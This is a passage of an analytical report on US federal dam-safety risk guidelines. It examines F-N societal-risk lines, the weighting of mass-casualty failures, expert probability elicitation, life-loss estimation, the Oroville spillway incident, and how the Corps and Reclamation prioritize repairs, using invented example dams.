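Suppose the engineers at the third invented dam can't tell whether the $2 million package would prevent 0.0001 deaths a year or 0.0008, so the ratio could be 46 or about 6. The owner must do the work if the owner has to prove that the ratio is above 10, but not if the engineers who want the filter have to prove that it is below 10. The multiplier is 10 in both cases, so the difference comes from who has the burden of proof. An economist could imitate the British rule by always using the estimate less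 favourable to the owner, but that would be a choice about who should bear the uncertainty, separate from the choice of multiplier.

The reply works well for Britain and reasonably well for FERC, which expects the dam owner to document the case. It works much less well for the Corps and Reclamation, which own the dams, estimate the risks and decide for themselves when to stop reducing them. At Reclamation, the burden even tends to fall on the team that wants an additional measure, which has to recommend it and show that it is practicable. If the team proposes nothing, no outside regulator makes the agency prove that further measures would have cost too much.

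## How the guidelines weigh mass-casualty failures

The $60 million repair to the hypothetical embankment would pass a net-benefit test if deaths in a large disaster counted about 37 times as much as the same number of separate deaths. People have long disputed whether deaths in a large disaster should count for more at all, such as whether one accident that kills 1,000 people is worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each.

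In its 2022 bulletin, the US Army Corps of Engineers described people as generally more averse to a single event with many deaths than to many events with one or two, even if the small events kill more people in total. It cited no study at that point in the text. FERC's *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines* (2016) contain almost the same sentences, with a reference to the British regulator.

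### How people react to large accidents

The Bureau of Reclamation repeats the comparison of highway deaths with an airliner crash in the manual it shares with the Corps. The comparison shows that large accidents get more attention, but not how much people would give up to avoid them. Cars and airliners also differ in other ways. Drivers, for example, have some control over the danger, while airline passengers have almost none. FERC lists control among the factors in how much risk society will tolerate, along with familiarity, dread, the benefits people receive and whether someone else imposed the risk.

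Psychologists who study risk perception have found that people tend to dread hazards that could kill many at once, which supports the Corps. But the number of deaths is a poor guide to the strength of the reaction. Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff argued in 1984 that people also read an accident as a signal, so a small accident can have enormous consequences if it makes them think worse ones are coming. The three psychologists concluded that policymakers shouldn't rely on any formula that uses only the number of deaths.

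American dams seem to fit this account. The Teton failure killed eleven people and helped bring about the 1978 Act. The Oroville spillway incident killed nobody, yet it led Reclamation to widen its risk process to cover events unlikely to kill anyone. According to the shared manual, legislation usually follows if large accidents happen more often than society will tolerate. A limit that heads off legislation serves partly to protect the agency, which is a different aim from preventing the worst harm.

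FERC says researchers can measure public attitudes by inferring them from the risks society has accepted or by asking people in questionnaires. It considers either method a job for social scientists. Too few deadly dam failures have happened recently in the United States for the first method to work well, and people may have accepted past risks only because they had no choice. The claim about aversion is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured that aversion for dams.

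Large disasters may also do extra harm regardless of the public's attitude. The shared manual mentions the effect of multiple deaths on a community's psyche. A town that loses 150 people in one night may lose its doctor and main employers, and the survivors have fewer neighbours to help them. The dam safety committee of New South Wales in Australia adds that a disaster with more than 1,000 deaths might be too expensive for anyone but the federal government to handle.

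### The economists' objection

*What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) recommends minimising the average harm from accidents. If every death counts equally, one accident with 1,000 deaths is as bad as 1,000 accidents with one death each. An agency that gave deaths in large accidents ten times the weight would pay up to ten times as much to prevent each of those deaths, and would save fewer people with the same budget.

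Under this rule, an analyst can still account for the doctor and the employers by estimating the extra harm that a large disaster would do and adding it to the value of the deaths, as the engineering consultant Høj recommends in *F-N Criterion lines*. Høj and the economists oppose building an unexplained allowance for that harm into the slope of a line.

### What the slopes mean

The Corps' societal line has a slope of -1, so for dams that could each fail in only one way, it gives every death equal weight. A failure that would kill 1,000 people has to be a hundred times less likely than one that would kill 10, so two such dams exactly on the line would each have 0.001 expected deaths a year. The agencies appeal to society's aversion to large accidents, but for dams like these their line gives no extra weight to them.

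A steeper line does. If the limit is $L/N^{\alpha}$, where $-\alpha$ is the slope on the logarithmic chart, then every dam on the line satisfies

$$\text{probability} \times N^{\alpha} = L$$

Treating all these dams as equally acceptable amounts to counting $N$ deaths as $N^{\alpha}$ units of harm. With $\alpha = 2$, each death in a 100-death disaster counts as much as 100 single-death accidents.

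The Netherlands has used a slope of -2 for chemical plants and similar hazardous sites. The table compares the Dutch line with the American one.

| Deaths | American line (slope -1) | Dutch line (slope -2) | Weight of each death on the Dutch line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year | 10 |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 1,000 |

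Høj converts such weights into money, at 7 million Swiss francs per death. A slope of -2 implies that a disaster with 1,000 deaths would do nearly 7 trillion francs of harm beyond the ordinary value of the lives. With a slope of -3, the figure is about 7,000 trillion francs, while the world produces less than 100 trillion francs' worth of goods and services a year. Probably nobody who drew a steep line had harm on this scale in mind.

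The choice of slope can easily decide whether a repair is worthwhile. Squaring the deaths for each of the embankment's failure modes gives

$$0.00005 \times 40^2 + 0.00001 \times 150^2 + 0.000002 \times 300^2 = 0.485$$

weighted deaths a year, compared with 0.0041 without the extra weight. At $13 million each, removing nine-tenths of them would be worth about $5.7 million a year, including avoided damage. The repair costs $1.8 million a year. It returned four cents on the dollar when all deaths counted equally, and now it returns more than three dollars. It would break even at an exponent of about 1.77, and no study of public attitudes could settle whether the right exponent is 1.7 or 1.8.

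### A dangerous dam that passes

An F-N line can mislead even with a slope of -1 if a dam could fail in many ways. A failure that kills 30 people adds its probability to the curve at every number from 1 to 30, so the heights of the curve, added together, give the expected deaths:

$$\text{annualized life loss} = \sum_{N \ge 1} F(N)$$

Suppose a dam has many possible failures, which would kill between 10 and 1,000 people, and its curve follows the limit all the way along that range. The chance of 10 or more deaths is 0.0001 a year. No failure would kill fewer than 10, so the curve has the same height from 1 to 10. After that its height is $0.001/N$:

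$$10 \times 0.0001 + \sum_{N=11}^{1000} \frac{0.001}{N} \approx 0.001 + 0.0046 = 0.0056$$

This dam passes if its curve runs just below the line. Another dam could fail in only one way, which would kill 100 people and has a probability of 0.000012 a year. It fails the test because the limit at 100 deaths is 0.00001 a year, but its expected deaths are only 0.000012 × 100 = 0.0012 a year. The dam that passes would kill nearly five times as many people on average. Høj finds an even larger gap, a factor of 7.5, for a curve that touches the line at every number from 1 to 1,000.

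An agency that used only the F-N line would therefore repair the less dangerous dam. According to *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*, F-N charts are the most widely used criteria in places that explicitly consider risk in dam-safety decisions. The American agencies, including FERC, guard against this error by also limiting expected deaths to 0.001 a year. Both dams exceed that limit, and the one with many failure modes exceeds it by far more.

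### Evans and Verlander's proof

Evans and Verlander argued that F-N lines can lead to unreasonable decisions and also to inconsistent ones. Their argument starts by measuring how bad a system is at its worst point. If $C(N)$ is the height of the limit, the measure is

$$v = \max_N \frac{F(N)}{C(N)}$$

A system is just tolerable when $v = 1$, and a larger $v$ is worse. The rest of the curve makes no difference.

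The embankment shows how this can lead to an unreasonable choice. Its worst point is at 40 deaths, where the curve is about 2.5 times the limit. Suppose the agency can afford either to stop overtopping completely or to halve the chance of internal erosion. Stopping overtopping would prevent 0.0015 expected deaths a year and lower $v$ to 2.08. Halving the erosion risk would prevent only 0.0010 but lower $v$ to 1.8. An agency that used $v$ to choose would reduce the erosion risk and leave the 150-death flood failure as likely as before, even though societal limits are usually meant to prevent large disasters.

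The inconsistency appears when someone combines two systems. If each is just tolerable on its own, the two together should also be just tolerable, so the combined limit has to be the sum of the separate limits. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give an example with a limit of $1/N$. One system has 0.1 accidents a year with 10 deaths each, and the other has 0.01 accidents a year with 100 deaths each. Both have $v = 1$. For the pair, the limit is $2/N$ and the curve is highest relative to it at 10 deaths:

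$$v = \frac{(0.1 + 0.01) \times 10}{2} = 0.55$$

So two systems that each use up their whole allowance seem to use only about half of it together.

The same thing can happen with dams that fail the test. Suppose one dam has a yearly probability of 0.00018 of killing 10 people, and another has a yearly probability of 0.000018 of killing 100. Each probability is 1.8 times the Corps' limit. If the limits are doubled for the pair, the two dams together have a 0.000198 chance of 10 or more deaths, against a limit of 0.0002, and a 0.000018 chance of 100 or more, against a limit of 0.00002. An agency would reject each dam separately but accept them as a pair. A limit on expected deaths doesn't have this problem. It would reject each dam, with 0.0018 expected deaths a year against a limit of 0.001, and also the pair, with 0.0036 against a combined limit of 0.002.

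Agencies can reply that they never decide by the chart alone. FERC tells its teams not to base decisions solely on where a risk estimate falls, and the Bureau of Reclamation calls its chart a visual aid "without any deeper mathematical meaning". This reduces the damage a misleading chart can do, but it isn't a reason to use one.

A better reply is that the requirement in the proof suits a rule for trading one harm against another, but a limit may have a different purpose. Someone might hold that no town should face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of losing 100 people. This claim about each town doesn't imply that two towns can pool their allowances. But the agencies apply their limits to dams, not towns, so the reply only partly fits what they do.

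Evans and Verlander's alternative also requires someone to judge how much worse a 1,000-death disaster is than a single death, which the F-N line leaves implicit. If the disaster is 1,000 times as bad, their rule depends only on expected deaths and costs. The American agencies have already accepted much of this approach by limiting expected deaths.

### Above a thousand deaths

Reclamation's line is flat at 1 in a million a year above 1,000 deaths, so the permitted number of expected deaths rises with the death toll. It is 0.001 a year for a failure that would kill 1,000 people, 0.01 for 10,000 and 0.1 for 100,000. A flat line corresponds to an exponent of zero, which is the opposite of an aversion to large accidents because deaths beyond the first 1,000 don't affect whether the dam meets the limit.

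The Bureau of Reclamation defends the floor mainly on cost. A dam at the floor is also a hundred times less likely to fail than the basic limit allows, so each resident downstream is very well protected.

This is a good argument about individual residents but a weaker one about value for money. A dam at the floor that could kill 10,000 people and a dam with a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of killing 20 both lie exactly on Reclamation's line. Halving the failure probability would prevent 0.005 expected deaths a year at the first dam and 0.0005 at the second, so work on the large dam is better value unless it costs more than ten times as much. It may well cost that much, since engineers have probably already made the easy improvements to such a dam, but Reclamation sets the floor for every dam without knowing what the work would cost. At $13 million per death and 3 percent interest, halving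 the large dam's risk is worth about $2.2 million before counting any property. An economist would approve a $1 million improvement there even though the dam already meets the limit, so the net-benefit test can require more than the guideline in this part of the chart.

Australia went further in the same direction. According to the shared manual, the Australian National Committee on Large Dams set its floor at 1 in a million a year in 1994, then raised it to 1 in 100,000 for existing dams in 2003. Under the 2003 rule, an existing dam that could kill 10,000 people is allowed 0.1 expected deaths a year, a hundred times the figure for smaller disasters. The committee admitted that its floors were "without precedent" but saw no alternative except to abandon such dams.

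Since 2022, the Bureau of Reclamation has tried to compensate for the floor by expecting more ALARP improvements as potential deaths increase, but its chart shows this only as a general trend. A team can't tell whether a dam that threatens 10,000 people justifies ten times as much spending as one that threatens 1,000, or only slightly more. An expected-deaths calculation would at least give the team a starting point. FERC and the Corps use a special review for these cases, whose outcome is just as hard to predict.

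### One limit for each facility

Reclamation applies its limits to each facility, which consists of a reservoir, its main dam and any smaller dikes. The estimate of one failure in about 28 years assumes that all 360 of Reclamation's dams and dikes are separate facilities, each at the limit of 1 in 10,000. If the failures were also independent, the chance of at least one in any 30 years would be about two in three.

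If the roughly one thousand dams that Reclamation and the Corps own were all at the limit, one would fail about every ten years on average. The true rate would be lower because some facilities include several structures. With 250 facilities, for example, one would fail every 40 years on average.

The guidelines don't cap this total. That is odd if the limits are strict because of how society reacts to disasters, since the public would presumably react to the failure of any federal dam and wouldn't care which one it was. A net-benefit test wouldn't cap the total either, because an economist would accept whatever risk remained after every repair whose benefits exceeded its cost.

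Separate limits for each dam make more sense as protection for individuals, but they still don't cap a person's combined risk from more than one dam. The Bureau of Reclamation does not add up the risks to a city where two dammed rivers meet. Someone who would certainly die if either dam failed could face a yearly risk of nearly 0.0002, almost twice the basic limit, even though both dams met the guidelines.

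The result can also depend on what counts as one facility. Suppose a main dam and a dike each have a failure probability of 0.00006. If they hold back the same lake, their total of 0.00012 is above the limit. If they hold back separate lakes, each is below the limit, even if the same people live below them.

The total permitted risk also grows whenever the agency adds a dam. Reclamation addresses this through what it calls *risk neutrality*. When it considers building a dam, taking one over from another owner or changing how it operates a reservoir, it prefers options that don't noticeably increase the risk of the facility or of all its dams together. It has set no numerical limit on the combined risk, and managers may accept an increase if the benefits are large enough. They may also take over a dam that is above the limit for a single dam, for instance when its owner can't maintain it and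 the people downstream would be in more danger if Reclamation refused.

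## Whether the probability estimates can bear the weight

The arguments about the embankment above the small town all depend on an assumed 0.0041 expected deaths a year. At a real dam, engineers have to estimate that number for a structure that has never failed and whose weak points are mostly hidden. If the estimate is ten times too high, the embankment meets both agencies' limits, and nobody needs to decide how much extra weight to give a mass-casualty disaster.

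### How a team arrives at a probability

Specialists estimate the likelihood of floods and earthquakes before the risk team meets, following published procedures. For floods, they can use river gauges, rainfall studies and traces of ancient floods in the ground. A separate group judges how the dam would respond, usually without any comparable record.

According to the Bureau of Reclamation, this group takes each step of a failure mode and lists the factors that make that step more or less likely. The factors come from the dam's design and construction history, earlier calculations and recent observations. The estimators start from a neutral 0.5, or from a reference frequency if past incidents provide one, and move up or down according to the list. For example, a missing filter would raise the estimated probability that erosion continues once it has started.

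A facilitator runs the meeting and is responsible for keeping the numbers coherent. FERC recommends four to six qualified estimators for most judgments and doesn't let the facilitator add an estimate. Reclamation's facilitators don't usually estimate either, but they should challenge unreasonable figures and should stop the analysis if the team keeps misreading the evidence.

They also generally give outliers less weight. Suppose five estimators give a step a probability of 0.01 and a sixth gives it 0.2. The plain average is about 0.04, but Reclamation wants the average of the final range to match the majority, which would put it near 0.01. Discounting the sixth estimate cuts the estimated risk to about a quarter. This is sensible if the sixth estimator misunderstood the question, but dangerous if the other five missed something.

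Starting from 0.5 can bias the estimate. FERC's list of common biases includes anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number considered, and FERC warns that adjustments away from it "almost always end prematurely". If the right probability for a step is 0.001 and the team stops at 0.05, the estimate is 50 times too high. The result also depends on how many steps the team uses. Four steps left at 0.5 multiply to 1 in 16, and eight to 1 in 256, even if both chains describe the same physical process. A reference frequency is a better starting point where one exists.

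FERC also warns that a team drawn entirely from the owner or from one organization can be so biased that its results are invalid. That warning is awkward for the Corps and Reclamation, which assess dams they own. In a 2014 article, *Use and abuse of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy*, the engineer M. Granger Morgan criticized the wider practice of expert elicitation, which means obtaining numbers from specialists' judgment. Reclamation summarizes his criticism as saying that elicitation takes place in a "rhetorical minefield" where cognitive biases can skew the results.

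Reclamation replies that its estimators judge simple, tangible events, such as whether a crack will open, rather than the parameters of a statistical model. But people learn to judge such events well only if they find out fairly soon whether they were right, as FERC notes in its discussion of overconfidence. Dams fail so rarely that an engineer could estimate failure probabilities for a whole career without ever finding out clearly whether the estimates were accurate.

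Five outside experts reviewed the methods of the Corps, Reclamation and FERC after Congress ordered an independent study. In *Independent External Peer Review of the Risk Policies and Methodologies*, France, Baecher and colleagues (2020) supported the continued use of expert judgment where nothing better is available, but recommended historical data wherever possible. They found that the Corps and Reclamation's guidelines needed more detail on how to choose experts, combine their answers and correct for overconfidence. They generally preferred combining estimates with a mathematical rule to reaching consensus through discussion, which differs considerably from letting a facilitator decide how much an outlier should count.

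One such rule is Cooke's model, in which the organizers ask experts questions that the organizers already know the answers to, then give more weight to the experts who do well. Hathout, Vuillet and colleagues (2019), in *Expert judgments calibration and combination for assessment of river levee failure probability*, applied the model to levees and reported that it reduced cognitive biases. It is difficult to find test questions close enough to the real one. An expert who is good at predicting when a slope will slide may still be poor at predicting whether a dam will fail.

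### Counting deaths in a flood that hasn't happened

The Bureau of Reclamation bases its estimates of how many people a dam failure would kill mainly on past disasters. Under its *RCEM* (2015), engineers multiply the depth of the water by its speed to measure how severe the flood would be in each part of the valley. They then use that severity and the amount of warning people would get to read a fatality rate from a chart. If 2,000 people live in an area and the chart gives a rate of 0.02, the estimate is 40 deaths.

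The charts are based on about 60 floods over a hundred years, none of which suddenly flooded a very large city. France and colleagues point out that only a tenth of the cases had 50,000 or more people at risk, and that about four-fifths were more than 30 years old, so they largely predate modern warning systems. An engineer assessing a dam above a large city must therefore extrapolate from a handful of floods.

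The Corps, which has many dams above large populations, replaced a similar method with a computer simulation called HEC-LifeSim. It models how long officials take to recognize the danger and issue a warning, how the warning spreads, and when people leave. It then simulates traffic and calculates who the water catches and whether they survive.

The Corps compared LifeSim's predictions with three well-documented floods. The predictions were in line with the death tolls in New Orleans in 2005, where the flood under study killed 68 people, and at Kelly Barnes Dam in 1977, where 39 died. For the Joso levee failure in 2015, which killed two people, the model predicted about ten times too many deaths, largely because it doesn't explicitly represent rescue. Three cases are few for testing a model with so many adjustable inputs.

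France and colleagues thought the two methods might give comparable results once engineers allow for their uncertainties. LifeSim models more of what happens in a flood but needs more inputs that nobody knows well. The uncertainty is large with either method. Reclamation's range typically runs from a tenth of the best estimate to ten times it, and the top of the Corps' range is often a hundred times the bottom. An estimate of 40 deaths might therefore mean anything from 4 to 400.

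### What past failures can show

The historical record provides a partial check on the probabilities. *Comparison of Failure Modes From Risk Assessment and Historical Data* (Tatalovich, 1998) reports 99 failures in about 297,000 dam-years in the western United States, or 3.3 per 10,000 dam-years. Reclamation's dams had one failure in about 13,900 dam-years, or 0.7 per 10,000.

Tatalovich nevertheless concluded that Reclamation's dams were riskier than the average western dam. He counted accidents together with failures, and Reclamation had recorded 58 accidents, a much higher rate than other owners. He acknowledged that the agency also recorded accidents more carefully than they did. Counting only failures reverses the ranking.

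But one failure in 13,900 dam-years is too little data to estimate the true rate precisely. A standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 550,000 to 1 in 2,500 a year. Reclamation's limit of 1 in 10,000 is well inside that range, so the agency's record can't show whether its dams meet the limit on average.

Engineers can narrow the comparison to dams of the same type, height and age, but then they have even less data. Western rockfill dams had failed about once in 440 dam-years and earth dams about once in 3,600. Reclamation's ten rockfill dams had no failures in 507 dam-years. For groups of dams with no recorded failures, Tatalovich calculated what the rate would be if one failed tomorrow. His method gives about 1 in 500 per dam-year for all ten rockfill dams together, which is 20 times the limit. The true rate could easily be 1 in 500 or 1 in 50,000.

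### Reclamation's comparison of 1998

Tatalovich, a student whom Reclamation funded for the summer of 1997, also compared the historical rates with the estimates the agency's new risk teams were producing, using assessments for 16 dams. The table gives the yearly probability of each type of failure, in chances per million. Piping is a form of internal erosion.

| Type of failure | Historical rate | Average in the risk assessments | Assessed rate divided by historical rate |
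|---|---|---|---|
| Overtopping | 157 | 47 | 0.3 |
| Foundation | 19 | 1,340 | 71 |
| Piping | 95 | 32 | 0.3 |
| Sliding | 6.9 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Structural | 35 | 97 | 2.8 |
| Spillway | 8.9 | 68 | 7.7 |
| Earthquake | 6.9 | 185 | 27 |

The teams' average estimate for foundation failures was 71 times the historical rate, while their average for sliding was about a tenth of the historical rate for sliding. Only the structural and piping averages were within a factor of three of the historical rates, and overtopping was just outside that range.

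Some of the gap may be real. Teams tended to study dams that someone was already worried about, and a century of records contains few severe earthquakes. Extreme values can also distort the averages. The foundation figure is an average of 17 estimates, so a single estimate of 0.02 could account for most of it. Tatalovich reported that the assessments came relatively close to the historical rates once he removed the outliers. But if an outlier came from an actual dam assessment, the dam's owner would have had to act on it.

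The uneven errors matter more for setting priorities than a uniform error would. If every estimate were ten times too high, the most dangerous dam would still rank first, but if teams overstate the probability of foundation failures and understate that of sliding, a dam with a weak foundation could rank ahead of one that is more likely to fail by sliding. Tatalovich also found that none of the assessments he collected for large earth dams built after 1960 included a structural failure, although such dams had a historical structural failure rate of 6 in 10,000 a year.

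The study is nearly thirty years old, and Reclamation had only just begun to use quantitative risk analysis when it was done. It also compared different dams, so it couldn't show how much of the variation came from the teams. To measure that, several teams would have to assess the same dam independently. In 2020, France and colleagues were still recommending that the agencies use data on past incidents to check their subjective estimates. Accidents are well suited to this because they are far more common than failures. Accident records can show how often erosion starts, for example, even if it almost never destroys a dam.

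### The Oroville spillway

The Oroville incident exposed a different weakness. Oroville Dam, in northern California, is the tallest in the United States. The California Department of Water Resources owns it, and FERC regulates it. The concrete chute of its main spillway cracked above the drainage pipes almost as soon as it was built, and a lot of water flowed through the drains. Staff at first thought this was unusual but soon came to see it as normal.

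On February 7, 2017, water flowing down the spillway got under the slab through cracks and joints and lifted part of it away. The poor rock underneath eroded quickly. Operators closed the gates to inspect the damage, then had to choose between reopening the broken spillway and letting the lake rise. They also worried that debris in the river would cause the powerhouse to flood. They limited the releases, against the advice of engineers and geologists who by then had recognized how weak the rock was. On February 11, water flowed over the emergency spillway for the first time. By the next day FERC recorded enough erosion below it to put the structure at risk, and officials ordered the evacuation.

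The Independent Forensic Team (2018), which investigated the incident, found no single cause. Geologists had documented the poor rock before construction, but every later review, including repeated evaluations by reputable outside consultants, described it as good. Nobody had expected the slab to fail, although the team called its failure "inevitable".

Better arithmetic wouldn't have corrected this mistake, because any estimator who believed that the rock was sound would have given severe erosion a low probability. Six estimators with that belief would have agreed with each other, but agreement among experts is weak evidence when they all rely on the same wrong description of a site.

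The forensic team concluded that current practice dealt poorly with complex systems, in which physical flaws interact with people's decisions. It recommended a critical review of how engineers identify failure modes, including a comparison with methods in other industries. FERC (2018) had a panel examine the failure-mode sessions held from 2004 to 2014, along with the regular inspections, and suggest improvements.

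France and colleagues found that the agencies' risk-analysis guidelines didn't discuss human error, so estimates included it only implicitly, if at all. The team's estimate for the first invented dam uses a 0.1 chance that people fail to stop the erosion in time. If managers would hesitate as they did at Oroville, and the true chance is 0.5, that failure mode is five times as likely as the team thinks.

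### Incidents without a breach

A traditional failure mode has to end in a breach, so even a perfect list of failure modes would have left out what happened at Oroville. Since 2022, the Bureau of Reclamation has also asked its teams to look for *incomplete failure modes*, chains of events that cause serious damage but don't release the reservoir. To count, an incident has to be unlikely to kill anyone directly, but visible and unusual enough to cause public concern, do major economic or environmental harm, or make it harder for the agency to do its work.

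Teams estimate the yearly probability of an incident in much the same way as that of a breach. The probability is usually higher for an incident because fewer things have to go wrong. A team that dismissed a failure mode because its last step was so unlikely may find that the earlier steps alone would be a serious incident. The team places each incident on a four-by-four grid of probability and economic cost, which includes repairs, property damage, environmental clean-up and lost benefits. The grid shows which incidents are worst but sets no threshold for action. Reclamation may leave a threat alone and pay for the damage if it happens.

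The definition is vague, and Reclamation admits that different teams will come up with different incidents. It considers this useful because successive reviews should find more of them. This is a sensible answer to the problem of shared assumptions, but it can work only if later teams start afresh.

### Whether a factor of three matters

The Bureau of Reclamation doesn't claim that its estimates are precise, but argues that they are only part of the dam safety case and that an error of "a factor of two or three" should have little effect on decisions. The second claim is right for the embankment. If the estimate of 0.0041 expected deaths a year is three times too high, the true figure is about 0.0014, which is still above the limit of 0.001.

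The errors may well be larger. Suppose a failure mode has four steps, and estimators typically misjudge the probability of each by a factor of two. The product of the four estimates is typically wrong by a factor of four if the errors are independent, because some cancel out, but by a factor of 16 if they all lean the same way. Uncertainty in the death toll adds to this error. At the embankment, a tenfold error in the deaths alone could put the true figure anywhere from 0.0004 to 0.04.

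Reclamation's second answer is that low confidence is a reason to investigate. Most of the safety recommendations from its regular comprehensive reviews ask for a better understanding of the risk, for example through drilling or updated flood studies. This is a good way to handle ignorance that can be reduced at a reasonable cost. A few boreholes might show whether an embankment's foundation is cracked, but they wouldn't help much with a danger nobody has thought to look for, and they can't show how often extreme floods occur.

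### Estimates near one in a million

Reclamation's reply is weakest for failures that could kill more than 1,000 people, for which it limits the probability of failure to 1 in a million a year. Past failures can't confirm an estimate that low. To be 95 percent confident that a group of similar dams fails less often than that, engineers would need about three million dam-years without a failure. Tatalovich's record for the whole western United States covers a tenth as many dam-years and contains 99 failures.

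Engineers can estimate very small probabilities by multiplying larger ones. If a flood has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each year and a 1 in 100 chance of destroying the dam when it does, the yearly chance that such a flood destroys the dam is 1 in a million. But using this figure as the dam's total failure probability assumes that the team has found every important failure mode. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the team has missed one with a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000, that adds an expected 1 in 100,000 to the yearly failure probability, which is ten times the original estimate.

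| | Estimate of 1 in 10,000 a year | Estimate of 1 in a million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Failure modes the team found | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Allowance for one it may have missed | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Total | 0.00011 | 0.000011 |

The allowance raises the first dam's risk by only a tenth, but it makes the second dam's risk eleven times as high, and almost all of that risk comes from a possible flaw that the analysis left out. A long record of safe operation wouldn't be much reassurance, because a dam with such a flaw would still have a 95 percent chance of surviving fifty years.

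So an estimate of 1 in a million is better read as meaning that the team found nothing seriously wrong. That finding can help an agency decide to work on another dam first, but the estimate can't show that a dam above a large city is ten times safer than one estimated at 1 in 100,000. For dams above large cities, the agencies' less numerical questions, such as whether a second line of defence exists, probably deserve more weight than the estimate.

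### The same numbers in a net-benefit test

Cost-benefit tests don't avoid these problems, because the benefits of a repair depend on the same estimates of failure probability and deaths. They also require estimates that engineers don't need when comparing a dam with the limits on failure probability and deaths. FERC lists damage to buildings, roads and crops, the cost of replacing lost hydropower and water supplies, emergency response, and longer journeys while roads and bridges are closed.

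However, using more inputs doesn't always make a test's result less reliable. At the embankment, the $60 million repair fails the net-benefit test unless the estimated risk is too low by a factor of about 24. The finding that the dam exceeds the limit on expected deaths would change if the estimate were too high by a factor of just over four. The net-benefit result is more reliable here because it is further from its threshold. It is less reliable for the $500,000 warning system, whose $890,000 in benefits would no longer cover its cost if the estimate of expected deaths were too high by a factor of 1.8.

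For very rare disasters, the economist also has to decide how to handle a wide range of probability estimates. Suppose the large dam that could kill 10,000 people is equally likely to have a yearly failure probability of 1 in 10 million, 1 in a million or 1 in 100,000. Halving the middle figure is worth about $2.2 million, as before, but halving the average of the three, 3.7 in a million, is worth about $8 million. A $5 million improvement that halves the risk therefore fails the cost-benefit test on the middle estimate and passes on the average, which is the right figure for expected benefits. The decision depends mostly on the highest of the three figures, which accounts for nine-tenths of the average and is the one engineers are least able to check.

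Reclamation's design standards avoid some of this dependence on probability estimates by requiring certain features whatever the estimated risk. Applying a net-benefit test to each feature would require estimating how many deaths it would prevent.

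## What the guidelines have changed at federal dams

No law obliges the Corps or Reclamation to follow its own risk limits, and Congress, which pays for the large repairs, never voted on them. Even so, the agencies' procedures and budgets suggest that the limits affect decisions, since the agencies use risk estimates at nearly every step between an inspection and a construction contract. It is much harder to tell whether they would have repaired different dams under a net-benefit test.

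### Reclamation's path to a repair

The Bureau of Reclamation divides its dam-safety work into two programs, according to its *Budget Justifications and Performance Information Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Engineers in the evaluation program inspect and monitor dams, investigate problems, and decide whether a dam needs work. If it does, the corrective action program pays for the work, from planning to construction. The agency counted 497 dams in 2025 and classified 366 of them, at 243 facilities, as high or significant hazards. It had 15 active repair projects, with 8 in construction or closeout and 7 at an earlier stage.

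Congress must approve any project that costs more than $20 million. The $60 million repair to the invented embankment would need that approval, but the $500,000 warning system would not. The project's beneficiaries, such as irrigators, repay 15 percent of the money spent on corrective action, which would be $9 million for the embankment repair, but nothing for evaluations. Irrigators therefore have some reason to prefer another study to construction, unless the agency is keeping their reservoir low in the meantime.

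Lowering the reservoir is the main temporary measure, and it can remove much of the risk quickly. At the first invented dam, erosion can start only if the water reaches a critical level, which has a 0.1 chance in any year. If managers keep the lake low enough to cut that chance to 0.01, the yearly probability of an erosion failure falls from 0.0002 to 0.00002. The dam's expected deaths fall from 0.012 a year to 0.003, even if the flood risk stays the same. The dam would still exceed the limit on expected deaths, but lowering the lake would remove three-quarters of the risk before a repair had been designed.

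Under a strict net-benefit test, the restriction is justified only if its benefits outweigh what farmers and power customers lose from having less water. It prevents 0.009 expected deaths and $54,000 in expected damage a year, for a total annual benefit of about $171,000 at $13 million per death. Losses at a large reservoir could easily exceed that figure, so a manager who restricts one for safety is probably doing something the test would forbid.

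### The Corps' urgency classes

In 2005 the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers began a quick screening of all its dams, about 694 at the time, using information it already had. Its *Program Activities* records that the Corps judged more than 300 of them "actionable", meaning they posed moderate to extremely high risks. The Corps couldn't repair them all at once, so it needed a way to decide which could wait.

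It sorts dams into five classes, much like Reclamation's five priority ratings.

| Class | Urgency | Broad meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very high | The dam is close to failing, or the risk is extremely high |
| 2 | High | Engineers can foresee how a failure would begin, or the risk is very high |
| 3 | Moderate | The risk is moderate to high |
| 4 | Low | The risk is low, but the dam may not meet every essential engineering guideline |
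| 5 | Normal | The risk is tolerable and the dam meets the essential guidelines |

The US Army Corps of Engineers puts a dam in class 5 only if it has a low risk estimate and also meets a separate checklist of minimum requirements for flood capacity, soils and foundations, structures, instruments, and operation and maintenance.

The class affects what happens next. At a high-risk dam, the local district plans interim measures, such as a lower reservoir, closer monitoring or emergency exercises. Engineers then do an *issue evaluation study*, in up to two phases, to find out whether the suspected problem is real and how the risk compares with the tolerable-risk guidelines. If the problem is serious enough, a *modification study* compares ways of fixing it. The Army's civil works office must agree before construction, and the project then needs money from Congress. After the repair, the Corps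 evaluates the dam again. Periodic inspections and risk assessments continue throughout, and a dam may have to return to an earlier step because of them.

A risk that the Corps calls unacceptable can last for more than 15 years. At Isabella Dam, above Bakersfield in California, the Corps reduced the risk by holding the lake below its normal full level from 2006, but it did not finish the main construction work until 2022.

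### What 2,500 decisions can show

By its own count, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers has made more than 2,500 safety decisions supported by the principles behind its guidelines. It applies these principles to levees as well as dams. The Corps' *How Flood Mapping Tools Help USACE Decide to Invest in Dam* (2025) gives the agency's portfolio as more than 700 dams and 1,600 levee systems, so the average is little more than one decision for each. Some of those decisions may have been to leave a structure alone or study it further. The count is evidence that staff use the guidelines, but it doesn't measure how often the guidelines changed a decision.

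In the same account, the Corps claims that its Risk Management Center has saved taxpayers billions of dollars over 15 years by steering money to the most critical structures. It gives no breakdown, and the size of the saving depends on what the Corps would otherwise have done. The Corps says it often used to fix things as they broke. An agency that had planned to bring every old dam up to modern standards could also save billions by dropping that plan. Comparing the risk guidelines with either approach doesn't show how they perform against a net-benefit test.

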